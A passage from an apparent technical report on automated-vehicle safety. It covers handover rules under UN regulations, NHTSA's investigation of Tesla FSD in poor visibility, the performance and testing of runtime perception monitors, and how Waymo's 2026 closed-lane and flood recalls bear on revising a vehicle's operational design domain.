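A motorway system must therefore predict some exits from its ODD using information from beyond its own sensors, such as a map, a forecast or a report from a car that passed a minute earlier. Without such information, it has to keep driving safely outside its ODD for a while. If the car can detect a fog bank only as it enters, for example, detection, handover and braking take 18.5 seconds on the figures above.

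### What the UN rules require

The figures of ten seconds and 4 m/s² come from UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping on motorways since January 2021. Under its original text, if the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting its stopping manoeuvre, except after a severe failure. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s².

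The broader Regulation No. 185, which the UN's vehicle forum approved in June 2026, is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying agreement, who have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* includes a session report in which the working group's Japanese co-chair explains that the draft relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and reports from service than on pass/fail criteria. This approach suits time buffers, because the right buffer depends on speed, sensors and road, but it leaves the manufacturer to propose the buffer and the assessor to judge it.

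Some details of how to respond to an ODD exit are still under discussion in the accompanying guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a proposal by SAE that, after an ODD exit, features must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules, whether or not they have a fallback user. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* contains another proposal, to replace "the ADS" with "an ADS feature" in the passage about operation outside the ODD. The change matters for a car with several features, because one can leave its ODD while another is still inside its own.

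The person who takes over may also be unfit to drive. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that the system should then have to stop the handover and bring the car to a minimal-risk state itself. GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal among the working group's documents. Under such a rule, the system would need to monitor the driver as well as the road.

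China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems follows a similar schedule. GlobalAutoRegs dates the standard to 30 July 2026, and it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. A Level 3 system must perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre if the user fails to take over.

### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

Rules for driver assistance differ because the person remains the driver throughout. The UN text on these systems, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, states that they assist the driver but never replace them, and that the driver remains responsible for control. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, relies on a supervising driver in this way. ODD monitoring is still relevant to FSD because the system has to detect when its cameras' view becomes too poor and warn the driver in time.

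The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has been investigating since October 2024 whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system detects reduced visibility and responds appropriately. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust or fog. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

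FSD uses only cameras to perceive the road. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced a "degradation detection system" to recognise when the cameras' view was poor. This is the circular arrangement described above, since glare that hides a car can also hide the evidence that something is hidden. Some problems can still be detected from the camera image. Overexposure is easy to recognise, but thin dust that hides only distant vehicles is harder to detect.

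A late warning is of little use to the driver. At 30 m/s, an alert one second before impact leaves 30 metres to stop. Even with no reaction time, stopping takes 112 metres at 4 m/s² and 56 metres under hard emergency braking at 8 m/s².

Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles and added six more recent incidents. Transport Topics noted that this stage could provide the basis for a recall.

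The nine crashes do not give a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often FSD encountered glare or fog and warned the driver in time. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented a uniform search for such crashes, so there may be more. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would supply part of the data needed to calculate a rate.

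In the letter, the agency also asks for almost every quantity in the distance calculation. Tesla must give the time from when an obscurity first comes into view to its detection, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement. It must also list the conditions that the system cannot recognise and state how far the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Any developer who claims to detect ODD exits should have these numbers ready. The agency excludes conditions that the car can clear for itself, such as general rain with the wipers on. That is reasonable for a question about warnings, but rain in the air can still obscure a pedestrian 40 metres away when the wipers are on.

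In August, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to submit eight of its answers (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The extension did not cover the questions about detection times and distances, which were still due on 12 August. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

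## Detecting inputs the perception model cannot handle

A car can meet every condition in its ODD and still capture an image that its detector gets wrong. Rain gauges and maps can't detect a smear on the lens or a pedestrian who blends into a hedge. Developers therefore add learned monitors, which check the image or the numbers the detector computes from it, and reject the detector's result if something looks abnormal. These monitors are weaker than their published scores often suggest. In a test on runway images, three monitors together discarded 39% of the detector's correct results, but the error rate among the images they accepted fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

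### Three families of learned monitor

The simplest monitors measure a few statistics of each image and compare them with limits learned from the training data. The monitor that Dario and colleagues built for runway images uses brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. For each property, they fitted a curve to the values in the training images and set limits that exclude the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four values is outside its limits. This is an out-of-distribution monitor, which checks whether the input is unfamiliar. It runs before the detector, so it does not measure whether the detector would have handled the image correctly.

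The second family uses the internal features that the detector computes between the pixels and the final answer. A distance-based monitor stores the features of the training images and rejects an input whose features are far from all of them. A box monitor stores a range for each feature instead. Suppose one feature was between 2 and 5 in every correct training detection, and another was between −1 and 1. The monitor rejects a new detection with the values 3 and 4 because the 4 is outside the box's second range. In practice, the software sorts those training detections into clusters and draws a box around each, because a single box would enclose a lot of empty space.

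An alarm from this second family is ambiguous, because the features depend on both the image and the trained network. Dario and colleagues class these monitors as model-scope monitors, which look for signs that the output is wrong. Designers can target errors more directly by training the monitor on the detector's failures. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" differently, for an input that fails to activate the internal features the model relies on. By that definition, an input can be out of scope even if the output happens to be right, so anyone comparing two monitors should check which definition each uses.

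The third family, confidence and uncertainty scores, also addresses whether the output is likely to be wrong. The detector attaches a confidence score to each box, and the monitor rejects boxes with low scores. Alternatively, several networks process the same image, and the monitor measures how much they disagree. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes such scores as heuristics that correlate with perception faults but carry no formal guarantee. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) use a Bayesian network for an automated parking system to combine model and data uncertainty with current conditions such as fog and lighting, so the same detection can be treated as less reliable in fog than in clear air.

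### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues put three monitors in series. The first, an ODD monitor, compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the landing cone. Images that pass go to the image-statistics monitor and then to the detector, and a box monitor checks the detections. They tested the series on their 2,212 synthetic runway images and counted an error whenever the detector missed the runway or reported a false one.

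They score a monitor with three numbers, each a share of all images. The safety gain (SG) is the share of images that the detector got wrong and the monitor rejected. The residual hazard (RH) is the share that the detector got wrong and the monitor accepted. The availability cost (AC) is the share that the detector got right and the monitor rejected. From these a developer can calculate the error rate among accepted images, which the paper does not report:

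$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{accepted}) = \frac{RH}{1 - SG - AC}$$

This is the error rate of the results that the rest of the aircraft actually receives.

| Monitors | Errors rejected (SG) | Errors accepted (RH) | Correct results rejected (AC) | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
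| Boxes | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three monitors cut undetected errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images, but they rejected 40.8% of the images to do it. The detector had handled 79.8% of the images correctly, and the monitors rejected 39% of those (31.1% of all images). Rejecting the same number of images at random would have cut undetected errors to 12.0%, so the monitors' choice of which images to reject accounts for only 1.5 points of the 9.7-point improvement.

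The detector is wrong about as often inside the landing cone as outside it, so the ODD monitor hardly distinguishes correct results from incorrect ones. About 78% of the results it rejected were correct. The image-statistics monitor was no better, at about 79%, but the box monitor did better, at 62%. Used alone, the box monitor reduced the error rate to 18.1% and rejected 8% of the correct results. Adding the other two monitors reduced the error rate by only another 0.4 percentage points and raised the share of correct results rejected to 39%.

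The aircraft should still have an ODD monitor, and the monitor should reject even correct results when the aircraft is outside the cone. But the developer can't present those rejections as a way of catching the detector's errors.

The image-statistics monitor also rejected far more test images than expected. Its limits exclude 1% of the training images at each end of four properties, so it should reject at most 8% of images that resemble the training set, but it rejected 19%. The training images show only 22 runways and the test images show 79 others, so new surroundings probably account for much of the excess.

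The harm from these rejections depends on how they cluster, which this experiment does not measure because it treats each image separately. If the monitors rejected 41% of images at random, they would reject ten in a row in only about one of every 8,000 ten-image sequences, and the aircraft could wait for the next accepted image. If they instead rejected every image from certain approaches, the aircraft would have no runway detector for those landings. Dario and colleagues conclude that this level of availability is still insufficient for safety-critical systems.

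### Strong fog and moderate blur

The researchers then corrupted the test images in five ways, at three strengths each, and tried the image-statistics and box monitors again.

In the strongest fog, the runway detector made errors on 29% of the images, and the image-statistics monitor missed errors on only 1.2% of all images. It did so by rejecting about 95% of the images, including 94% of those the detector had handled correctly. The detector was still wrong on about 23% of the images the monitor accepted. The monitor therefore worked as a fog detector, and switching off the runway detector would have had nearly the same effect. Rejecting nearly every image may be the right response, since the ODD excludes fog. Dario and colleagues argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable for corruptions that rarely occur in practice.

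Moderate frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, harmed the detector more, raising its error rate to 38.6%. The monitor still rejected only 19% of the images, the same share as without corruption. The error rate among the images it accepted was about 41%, higher than with no monitor. This kind of blur moves pixels over short distances, so it probably has little effect on an image's overall brightness and saturation. The detector evidently depends on detail that none of the four statistics captures.

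The box monitor failed differently, rejecting 46% of the correct results but only 6% of the errors under the heaviest noise. It probably caught so few errors because most of them were missed runways. The monitor checks the features of detected runways, so it has nothing to check when the detector misses one. This weakness matters even more on the road, where the worst error is usually failing to detect a person.

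### Why unfamiliarity is a poor stand-in for error

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge every monitor by the errors it catches, whatever method it uses. One of their reasons is that "out-of-distribution" has no clear boundary. As they brightened a set of small photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. There is no clear step at which the photographs stop resembling the training data, so whoever builds the test set has to pick one. But once somebody has labelled a photograph, it is clear whether the classifier is right.

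They also simulated a perfect out-of-distribution monitor, which is easy because the experimenter knows which images came from the unfamiliar set. They tested it on 27 unfamiliar test sets and two networks. When the unfamiliar images showed entirely new classes, on which the classifier cannot be right, the perfect monitor still missed more than 7% of the errors in the median test, because the classifier also fails on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, the monitor did worse and also rejected many correct answers.

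Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and found that they ranked differently at spotting unfamiliar images than at catching the network's errors. The monitor that scores best on an out-of-distribution benchmark may therefore not be the best at catching errors. Guérin and colleagues advise fitting a monitor only on training images that the network gets right. Doing so raised the share of errors that a box monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. Dario and colleagues followed this advice for their own box monitor.

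Scoring monitors by the model's errors seems right for comparing them, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard. Unfamiliarity still matters, because the developer's test results are weak evidence of how the model handles inputs unlike any in the test set. Even if the model gets such an input right, nobody had grounds to expect it to. Scoring by errors also requires labelled examples of those errors, which don't exist for conditions that nobody has foreseen. An out-of-distribution monitor supports the premise that the data cover the conditions in use, while a model-scope monitor reduces the errors that remain where the data do cover them. It makes sense to report the two separately instead of adding up their rejections.

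### Missed objects in driving

Most studies of object detection summarise a monitor's performance with the AUROC. This is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested whether monitors can predict that a detector has missed a person, using everyday photographs rather than driving footage. Three out-of-distribution methods scored between 0.53 and 0.54, which supports Guérin and colleagues' argument. Zimmermann and colleagues' own monitor, which compares the detector's features with those of a large general-purpose vision model, scored 0.93. They trained it on photographs labelled by whether the detector had missed anyone. With the monitor set to reject 5% of the good images, the detector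 had found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, compared with 64.3% in all images. Part of that gain may come from rejecting crowded photographs, where a miss is most likely.

The advantage was smaller in new conditions. On photographs with rain, snow or fog, the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, including sketches and cartoons, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images, which contradicts its own results.

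Results on driving data are lower. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) predicts missed road users from several layers of a camera detector's features. Across two detectors and two public datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.91 and was always higher than that of a monitor based on confidence scores. On BDD100K, the larger and more varied dataset, the difference was less than 0.02. Some apparent false alarms on KITTI, the other dataset, occurred because the detector had correctly found distant vehicles that nobody had labelled.

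Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, track simple statistics of a lidar detector's features over four successive frames to catch failures that build up gradually. They tested this on 6,019 frames from nuScenes, and in 918 of them the detector had missed at least one road user in a corridor ahead of the car. The AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.69 for a single frame. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor must also flag 76% of the frames without one. It then flags about 79% of all frames, and only 18% of the flagged frames contain a miss. The detector's confidence scores did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.44, probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, including at least one that the detector scores highly. Yatbaz and colleagues propose the monitor as an extra signal that needs little computation, and say that it is not a safety mechanism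 on its own.

As a detector improves, a larger share of its monitor's alarms will be false unless the monitor improves too, because there are fewer misses to catch. Suppose the robotaxi's detector misses 0.4% of pedestrians, and its monitor performs as this lidar monitor did at a less sensitive setting, where it caught half of the failures and raised false alarms on 24% of the successes. In 100,000 encounters, the monitor would catch 200 of the 400 misses and raise about 24,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 120 would be real, so stopping for each one would be impractical. The car could instead slow down a little or briefly give more weight to the lidar, if it could do so all day safely and with little disruption.

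Objects that belong to no trained class are harder still to detect. Many monitors score only the boxes the detector proposes, so they never flag an object the detector ignores. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) reports that VOS, a well-known method of this kind, detected 16 of 557 obstacles (2.9%) in a set of real road images. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found that, with detectors trained on driving images, the methods they tested identified only about 3% to 9% of the unknown objects.

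Ilyas and colleagues added a class for unknown objects to the detector. They used a generative model to insert objects such as penguins into street images, then trained the detector to find them. It detected 85% of the obstacles, but about half of its reports of unknown objects were false. On photographs from the web, some of which showed flocks of sheep, it detected 57%.

Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, take the opposite approach and fine-tune the detector to treat unfamiliar objects as background. This cut false detections on such objects by 91% for a detector trained on BDD100K. That is an improvement if the only concern is wrong labels, but it could be dangerous for a car. The car still brakes for a camel that the detector labels as a horse, but it may not brake for one that the detector has learned to ignore.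 Before choosing between these methods, a developer has to decide which error does more harm.

### Assuring the monitor

A learned monitor also has training data and blind spots. Christensen and colleagues left neural out-of-distribution detectors out of their work on deriving ODDs because such a detector would need its own training, assurance and ODD. A monitor that checks four image statistics can avoid this regress, since a person can inspect the statistics and their limits. But the runway results show that such a simple monitor may catch little.

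Choosing the test set is the harder problem, because the choice of unfamiliar inputs can decide how well an out-of-distribution monitor appears to work. The image-statistics monitor that Dario and colleagues tested would have looked nearly perfect at preventing errors if they had tried only strong fog and heavy noise, but worse than useless if they had tried only moderate frosted blur. Both tests are reasonable, but neither indicates how the monitor would handle other unfamiliar inputs, such as images from a cracked lens.

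Shared benchmarks take the choice away from the individual designer, but they also have faults. The VOS team created the most common one for object detection and, according to *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), checked its unfamiliar images by hand to exclude known classes. But Wu and colleagues found that about 13% of the objects detected in those images do belong to known classes, so a detector is penalized for correctly finding a car in one of them. Montoya and colleagues found that benchmark scores can also omit failures. In one set of test images for detectors trained on driving data, a standard detector proposed no objects in 59% of the images. The published scores leave those images out, even though ignoring an object may be the most dangerous outcome.

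One improvement is to have a separate team choose the test conditions and keep them secret until the designers have fixed the monitor and its threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the usual form of this separation, in which model developers can access only the training set. For a monitor, the separate team has to withhold whole conditions, not just individual images. If the designers tuned the monitor on light fog, testing it on new images of heavy fog reveals little about its response to dirt.

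The sample size is then the number of conditions, not the number of images. Suppose the team draws 20 conditions at random from a long list and the monitor passes the test on all of them. With 95% confidence, it would fail on fewer than about 14% of the conditions on that list. This is a modest result for a lot of work, and it doesn't extend to conditions nobody has thought of, because the team can't sample them.

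Software can also search for situations that a monitor gets wrong. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) does this for a monitor that predicts collisions of a simulated car. It uses the monitor's current mistakes to generate new driving scenarios, then retrains the monitor on them. On dangerous situations that the monitor had previously missed, the retrained monitor scored up to 13.2 points higher than monitors retrained on scenarios chosen in other ways, on a measure that combines missed dangers and false alarms. The search can find situations that no designer would have listed, but only those that the simulator can produce. Once the monitor has trained on them, the developer needs other scenarios for the final test.

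It also helps to give the monitor a narrower task than recognising every unfamiliar input. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, the controller is designed to tolerate perception errors up to a stated bound, and the monitor predicts when the error will exceed it. For the robotaxi, the bound might be an error of half a metre in a pedestrian's position. Testers can measure violations in any accurately labelled recording without agreeing on whether the scene was unfamiliar.

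Recordings from ordinary driving are the best source for such a test, because they contain the detector's mistakes at their natural rate and nobody selected them to suit the monitor. The developer can identify pedestrians that the lidar detected but the camera missed, and count how many of those misses the monitor flagged. At a miss rate of 0.4%, finding 100 misses requires about 25,000 pedestrians. If the monitor flagged 60 of the 100, the developer can be 95% confident that it catches at least half of such misses, provided the misses are independent. The count would still exclude pedestrians that both sensors missed.

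The developer can then claim reduced risk for the kinds of miss in that sample, but not for conditions the sample doesn't contain. An out-of-distribution monitor may well help in those conditions too, but without evidence of how often it does, the developer should assume in the assurance argument that it doesn't.

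## Revising the domain after failures in service

Ordinary driving also reveals failures that no monitor flagged and no test included. After each one, the developer has to decide whether to repair the system, narrow the ODD, or do both. The developer saves the sensor data, records which versions of the software and the ODD were in use, and determines whether the conditions were inside that ODD. The fleet then avoids similar conditions while engineers find the cause and change the data, the software or the operating procedures. The fleet returns to those conditions once the developer can show that the change works.

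Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, went through these steps repeatedly in 2026 after its robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes.

### From Phoenix to the California ban

Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how the cars detect and respond to closures. According to The American Bazaar (2026), the restriction applied only in Phoenix.

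On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes. In June, Waymo recalled all 3,871 of its cars capable of driverless freeway driving. The recall was a software update, and customers didn't have to do anything because Waymo owns the cars.

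Waymo amended NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on 2 July. The new version describes software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also changed how it plans around scheduled closures and made its remote assistants better able to help. The filing contains no test results. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and the last ones received the update by 29 June.

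The cars entered closed lanes again in at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to a later recall filing reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 6 November Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three more cars drove into coned-off lanes on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

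On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways under both the deployment and driverless-testing permits (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The agency cited three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November and one that, the next day, tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. The 5 November entry is probably among the eight. If it is instead the event that Waymo dates to 9 November, it happened before the update and so is not evidence that the update failed. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

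Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, and it was still working on the remedy when Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) appeared.

Waymo says that the closed-lane events in the November recall caused no collisions or injuries. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes the company's description of "largely isolated incidents" and its figures for driverless miles overall, which are 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. That record is a good reason to let the cars keep driving on city streets, as the DMV did. But it is an average over all driving, so it is weak evidence about closed lanes. The 11 entries without a collision don't show that entering a closed lane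 is safe either. Even if the entries were independent, the chance of a collision per entry could be as high as about 24%, at 95% confidence.

### Were closed work zones inside the domain?

Freeways were clearly inside Waymo's ODD, since the June filing defines the recalled cars by their ability to drive there without a driver. The public documents, including both versions of the filing, don't show whether the ODD permitted, excluded or omitted closed work zones.

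The general rules for reading an ODD also don't settle whether Waymo's ODD includes freeway roadworks. ISO lists roadworks separately from road types, so permitting freeways doesn't automatically permit roadworks on them. If Waymo's document doesn't mention roadworks, the answer depends on whether the document uses restrictive or permissive mode.

An ODD does not need to permit driving in a closed lane, because ordinary traffic is not allowed there. But a car on a freeway will meet closures, and it has to recognise them and stay out. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* calls them a daily feature of American freeways. This suggests that the approach to a closure belongs inside the ODD of any freeway service, whether or not the ODD includes the closed lane itself.

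Excluding work zones from the written ODD would have changed which premise failed, but the claim would still have failed. Either the ODD included closures and the system performed badly within it, or it excluded them and the cars kept driving after leaving it. In both cases, the cars needed to recognise the closure and act on it.

American crash reports already have a field for whether the vehicle was within its ODD. A report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) marks an unrelated Waymo freeway crash as "Within ODD: Yes". A developer could fill in the same field for every incident, including those without a crash, and add the version of the ODD in force at the time.

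### Separating recognition from priority

For Phoenix, the filing lists failed recognition as the only fault. For the Bay Area, it states that the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, so it is unclear how many of the seven cars had each fault. The two faults need different repairs. More images of cones may help a car that didn't recognise the closure, but they won't help one that recognised it and drove in anyway to avoid another hazard.

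When a vehicle mishandles a road closure, engineers can replay the recording to find out whether perception or planning failed. They check whether the perception system reported the closure in time, then insert a correct report by hand and run the planner again.

| Original report of the closure | Planner's choice with a correct report | Where the fault is |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Stays out | Perception |
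| Correct and in time | Enters | Planning |
| Missing | Enters | Both |
| Late or uncertain | Stays out | Perception, or how the planner treats doubt |

Even if a detector finds every cone, the system can fail to infer that the row of cones closes a lane. The detector would still get a perfect test score, so the developer also has to test whether the system recognises the closure.

Planning failures also need their own coverage. Recorded closures on otherwise empty freeways would never make the planner choose between the cones and, for example, a lorry braking in the open lane. The developer needs closures combined with other hazards, and pairwise counting can find missing combinations of this kind.

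The second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November concerns a different fault. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but then had its view of the officer blocked. The car has to retain an instruction after the officer who gave it is out of view, so better recognition of uniforms would probably not have helped.

### Flooded roads

The recall over flooded roads shows that a system can perceive a dangerous condition and still respond badly. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that was potentially too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). *Waymo Recalls 3,800 Robotaxis Due To Flood Risk* (RTTNews) reports that floodwater in Texas washed an empty robotaxi into a creek.

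The car would have passed a test of water detection alone. But the word "potentially" matters, because the car had to act without knowing how deep the water was. A developer can improve the depth estimate or make the planner stop the car when the depth is uncertain. The second option is probably quicker, though the car will then stop at some harmless puddles.

The same day, Waymo changed the system's "approved scope of operation", a term close in meaning to ODD, to exclude conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It enforced the change through weather-related controls and the cars' maps. The restriction is sensible because the fleet can apply it without any car having to detect water. However, it also removes some dry roads from service during storms, and it doesn't cover floods unrelated to weather, such as those from a burst water main.

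Planned freeway closures allow a similar approach. The Phoenix closures were scheduled, so a good feed of official notices could have kept the cars away even if they misread every sign. Only a ban on all freeway driving reliably avoids unannounced closures. That is much coarser than the flood restriction because it also rules out all the uneventful freeway driving.

### What evidence should reopen a removed condition

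A DMV spokesperson said the agency will lift its restriction when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). According to Potter, the agency wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Neither account gives a figure for how reliable the system must be, so Waymo will presumably have to propose one.

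Replaying the old incidents with the new software is a necessary first test, but a weak one, because engineers wrote the software with those incidents in mind. The developer also needs to test the software on road closures the engineers haven't seen, with different signs, cone layouts, light and surrounding traffic.

To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they meet, a developer needs about 3,000 independent closures without an entry. If a test car meets a new closure every 500 miles, 100 cars driving 200 miles a day would need 75 days. Potter reports that Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect this kind of evidence. Each time a specialist steers away from the cones, the developer has to work out whether the car would otherwise have entered the closure.

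The sample should consist of closures rather than cars, because cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same cones, and the 13 spring entries happened on only three dates.

Even one entry per 1,000 closures may be too many, because a fleet that meets 500 closures a day would still enter one every two days. To show a rate of no more than one entry a year, the developer would need nearly 550,000 closures without an entry, far more than it could encounter before reopening. The case for reopening therefore has to rest partly on other safeguards, such as closure notices, slowing down near cones, and a rule that removes a stretch of road from every car's map as soon as one car enters a closure there. The developer can test each safeguard separately, then reopen in one city with a few cars and agree in advance how many entries would end the trial.

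Installing an update on every car doesn't show that the repair worked. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall because its cars stopped for school buses but set off again too early. By then every affected car had the new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Claims Journal reports that NHTSA has since opened a query into whether the update failed, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. The freeway incidents also suggest allowing more time before concluding that a repair worked. The eight reported for autumn began on 1 October, more than three months after the cars returned, so a trial that ended in July might have found no problems.

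### How coverage evidence goes stale

The evidence for a repaired system can also become outdated. The developer of the imaginary robotaxi, for example, has 4,100 images of dry nights under working street lamps. If the city replaces its orange lamps with white ones, the ODD still permits the same streets and the trace table still lists 4,100 images, but none of them shows the streets under the new light. The developer can keep the old images for training but has to test the detector on new pedestrians under the white lamps.

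New sensors have the same effect across the whole table at once. A camera mounted 30 cm higher sees cones from a different angle, and a different exposure changes how their reflective bands look at night. Waymo's January *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026) refers to the DMV's approval of both a new vehicle platform and a larger territory. When both change, the new vehicle needs tests on the old streets, and the new streets need their own frequencies and their own search for unlisted conditions.

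A larger fleet will enter more closures even if the software's error rate stays the same. The flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles and the November freeway recall 4,488, about 18% more. If each car encounters closures as often as before, an unchanged error rate produces about 18% more entries. The developer should track both the total number of entries, because that is what road workers experience, and the number per closure encountered, which shows whether the software has improved.

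Restricting a condition makes its evidence age faster, because the fleet stops collecting driverless experience in it. Evidence from before a long pause comes from older software and from the roads as they were then. It's worth listing in each row of the trace table the changes that would force a new test, such as a new camera, a new lamp type or a planner update, instead of relying on a fixed expiry date.

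### Restriction or redefinition

A developer can nearly always make a safety claim true by narrowing the ODD, so every restriction made after an incident deserves some suspicion. Suppose a fleet has 20 incidents in 10 million miles, a rate of 2.0 per million, and eight of them happened in the 100,000 miles it drove near roadworks. If the developer declares afterwards that roadworks were never in the ODD and drops those miles and incidents, the rate becomes 12 / 9.9, or about 1.2, although nobody is any safer. If the developer instead keeps the cars away from roadworks, next year's rate may fall to 1.2, but last year's remains 2.0.

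An incident should count against the operational design domain that was in force when it happened, even if the developer later narrows that domain. Any new restriction should change where the cars go and depend on something the cars or a dispatcher can detect. The developer should also state the conditions under which it would lift the restriction.

Waymo mostly handled its restrictions well. It took its cars off the freeways and reported their entries into closed lanes as a defect, instead of arguing that closed lanes were out of scope. In its flood recall filing, it defined the defective product as the system before the operational changes of 20 April, so narrowing the scope didn't excuse the earlier failure. NHTSA didn't accept the narrower scope as the final repair. In its letter acknowledging the recall, it recorded the remedy as not supplied and required an amended report.

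When a developer revises an ODD after a failure, outsiders can't see the earlier version, so they can't check whether it permitted driving in closed lanes or on flooded roads. A regulator could fix this by requiring developers to file each version of the ODD, with its date, before the cars start using it.
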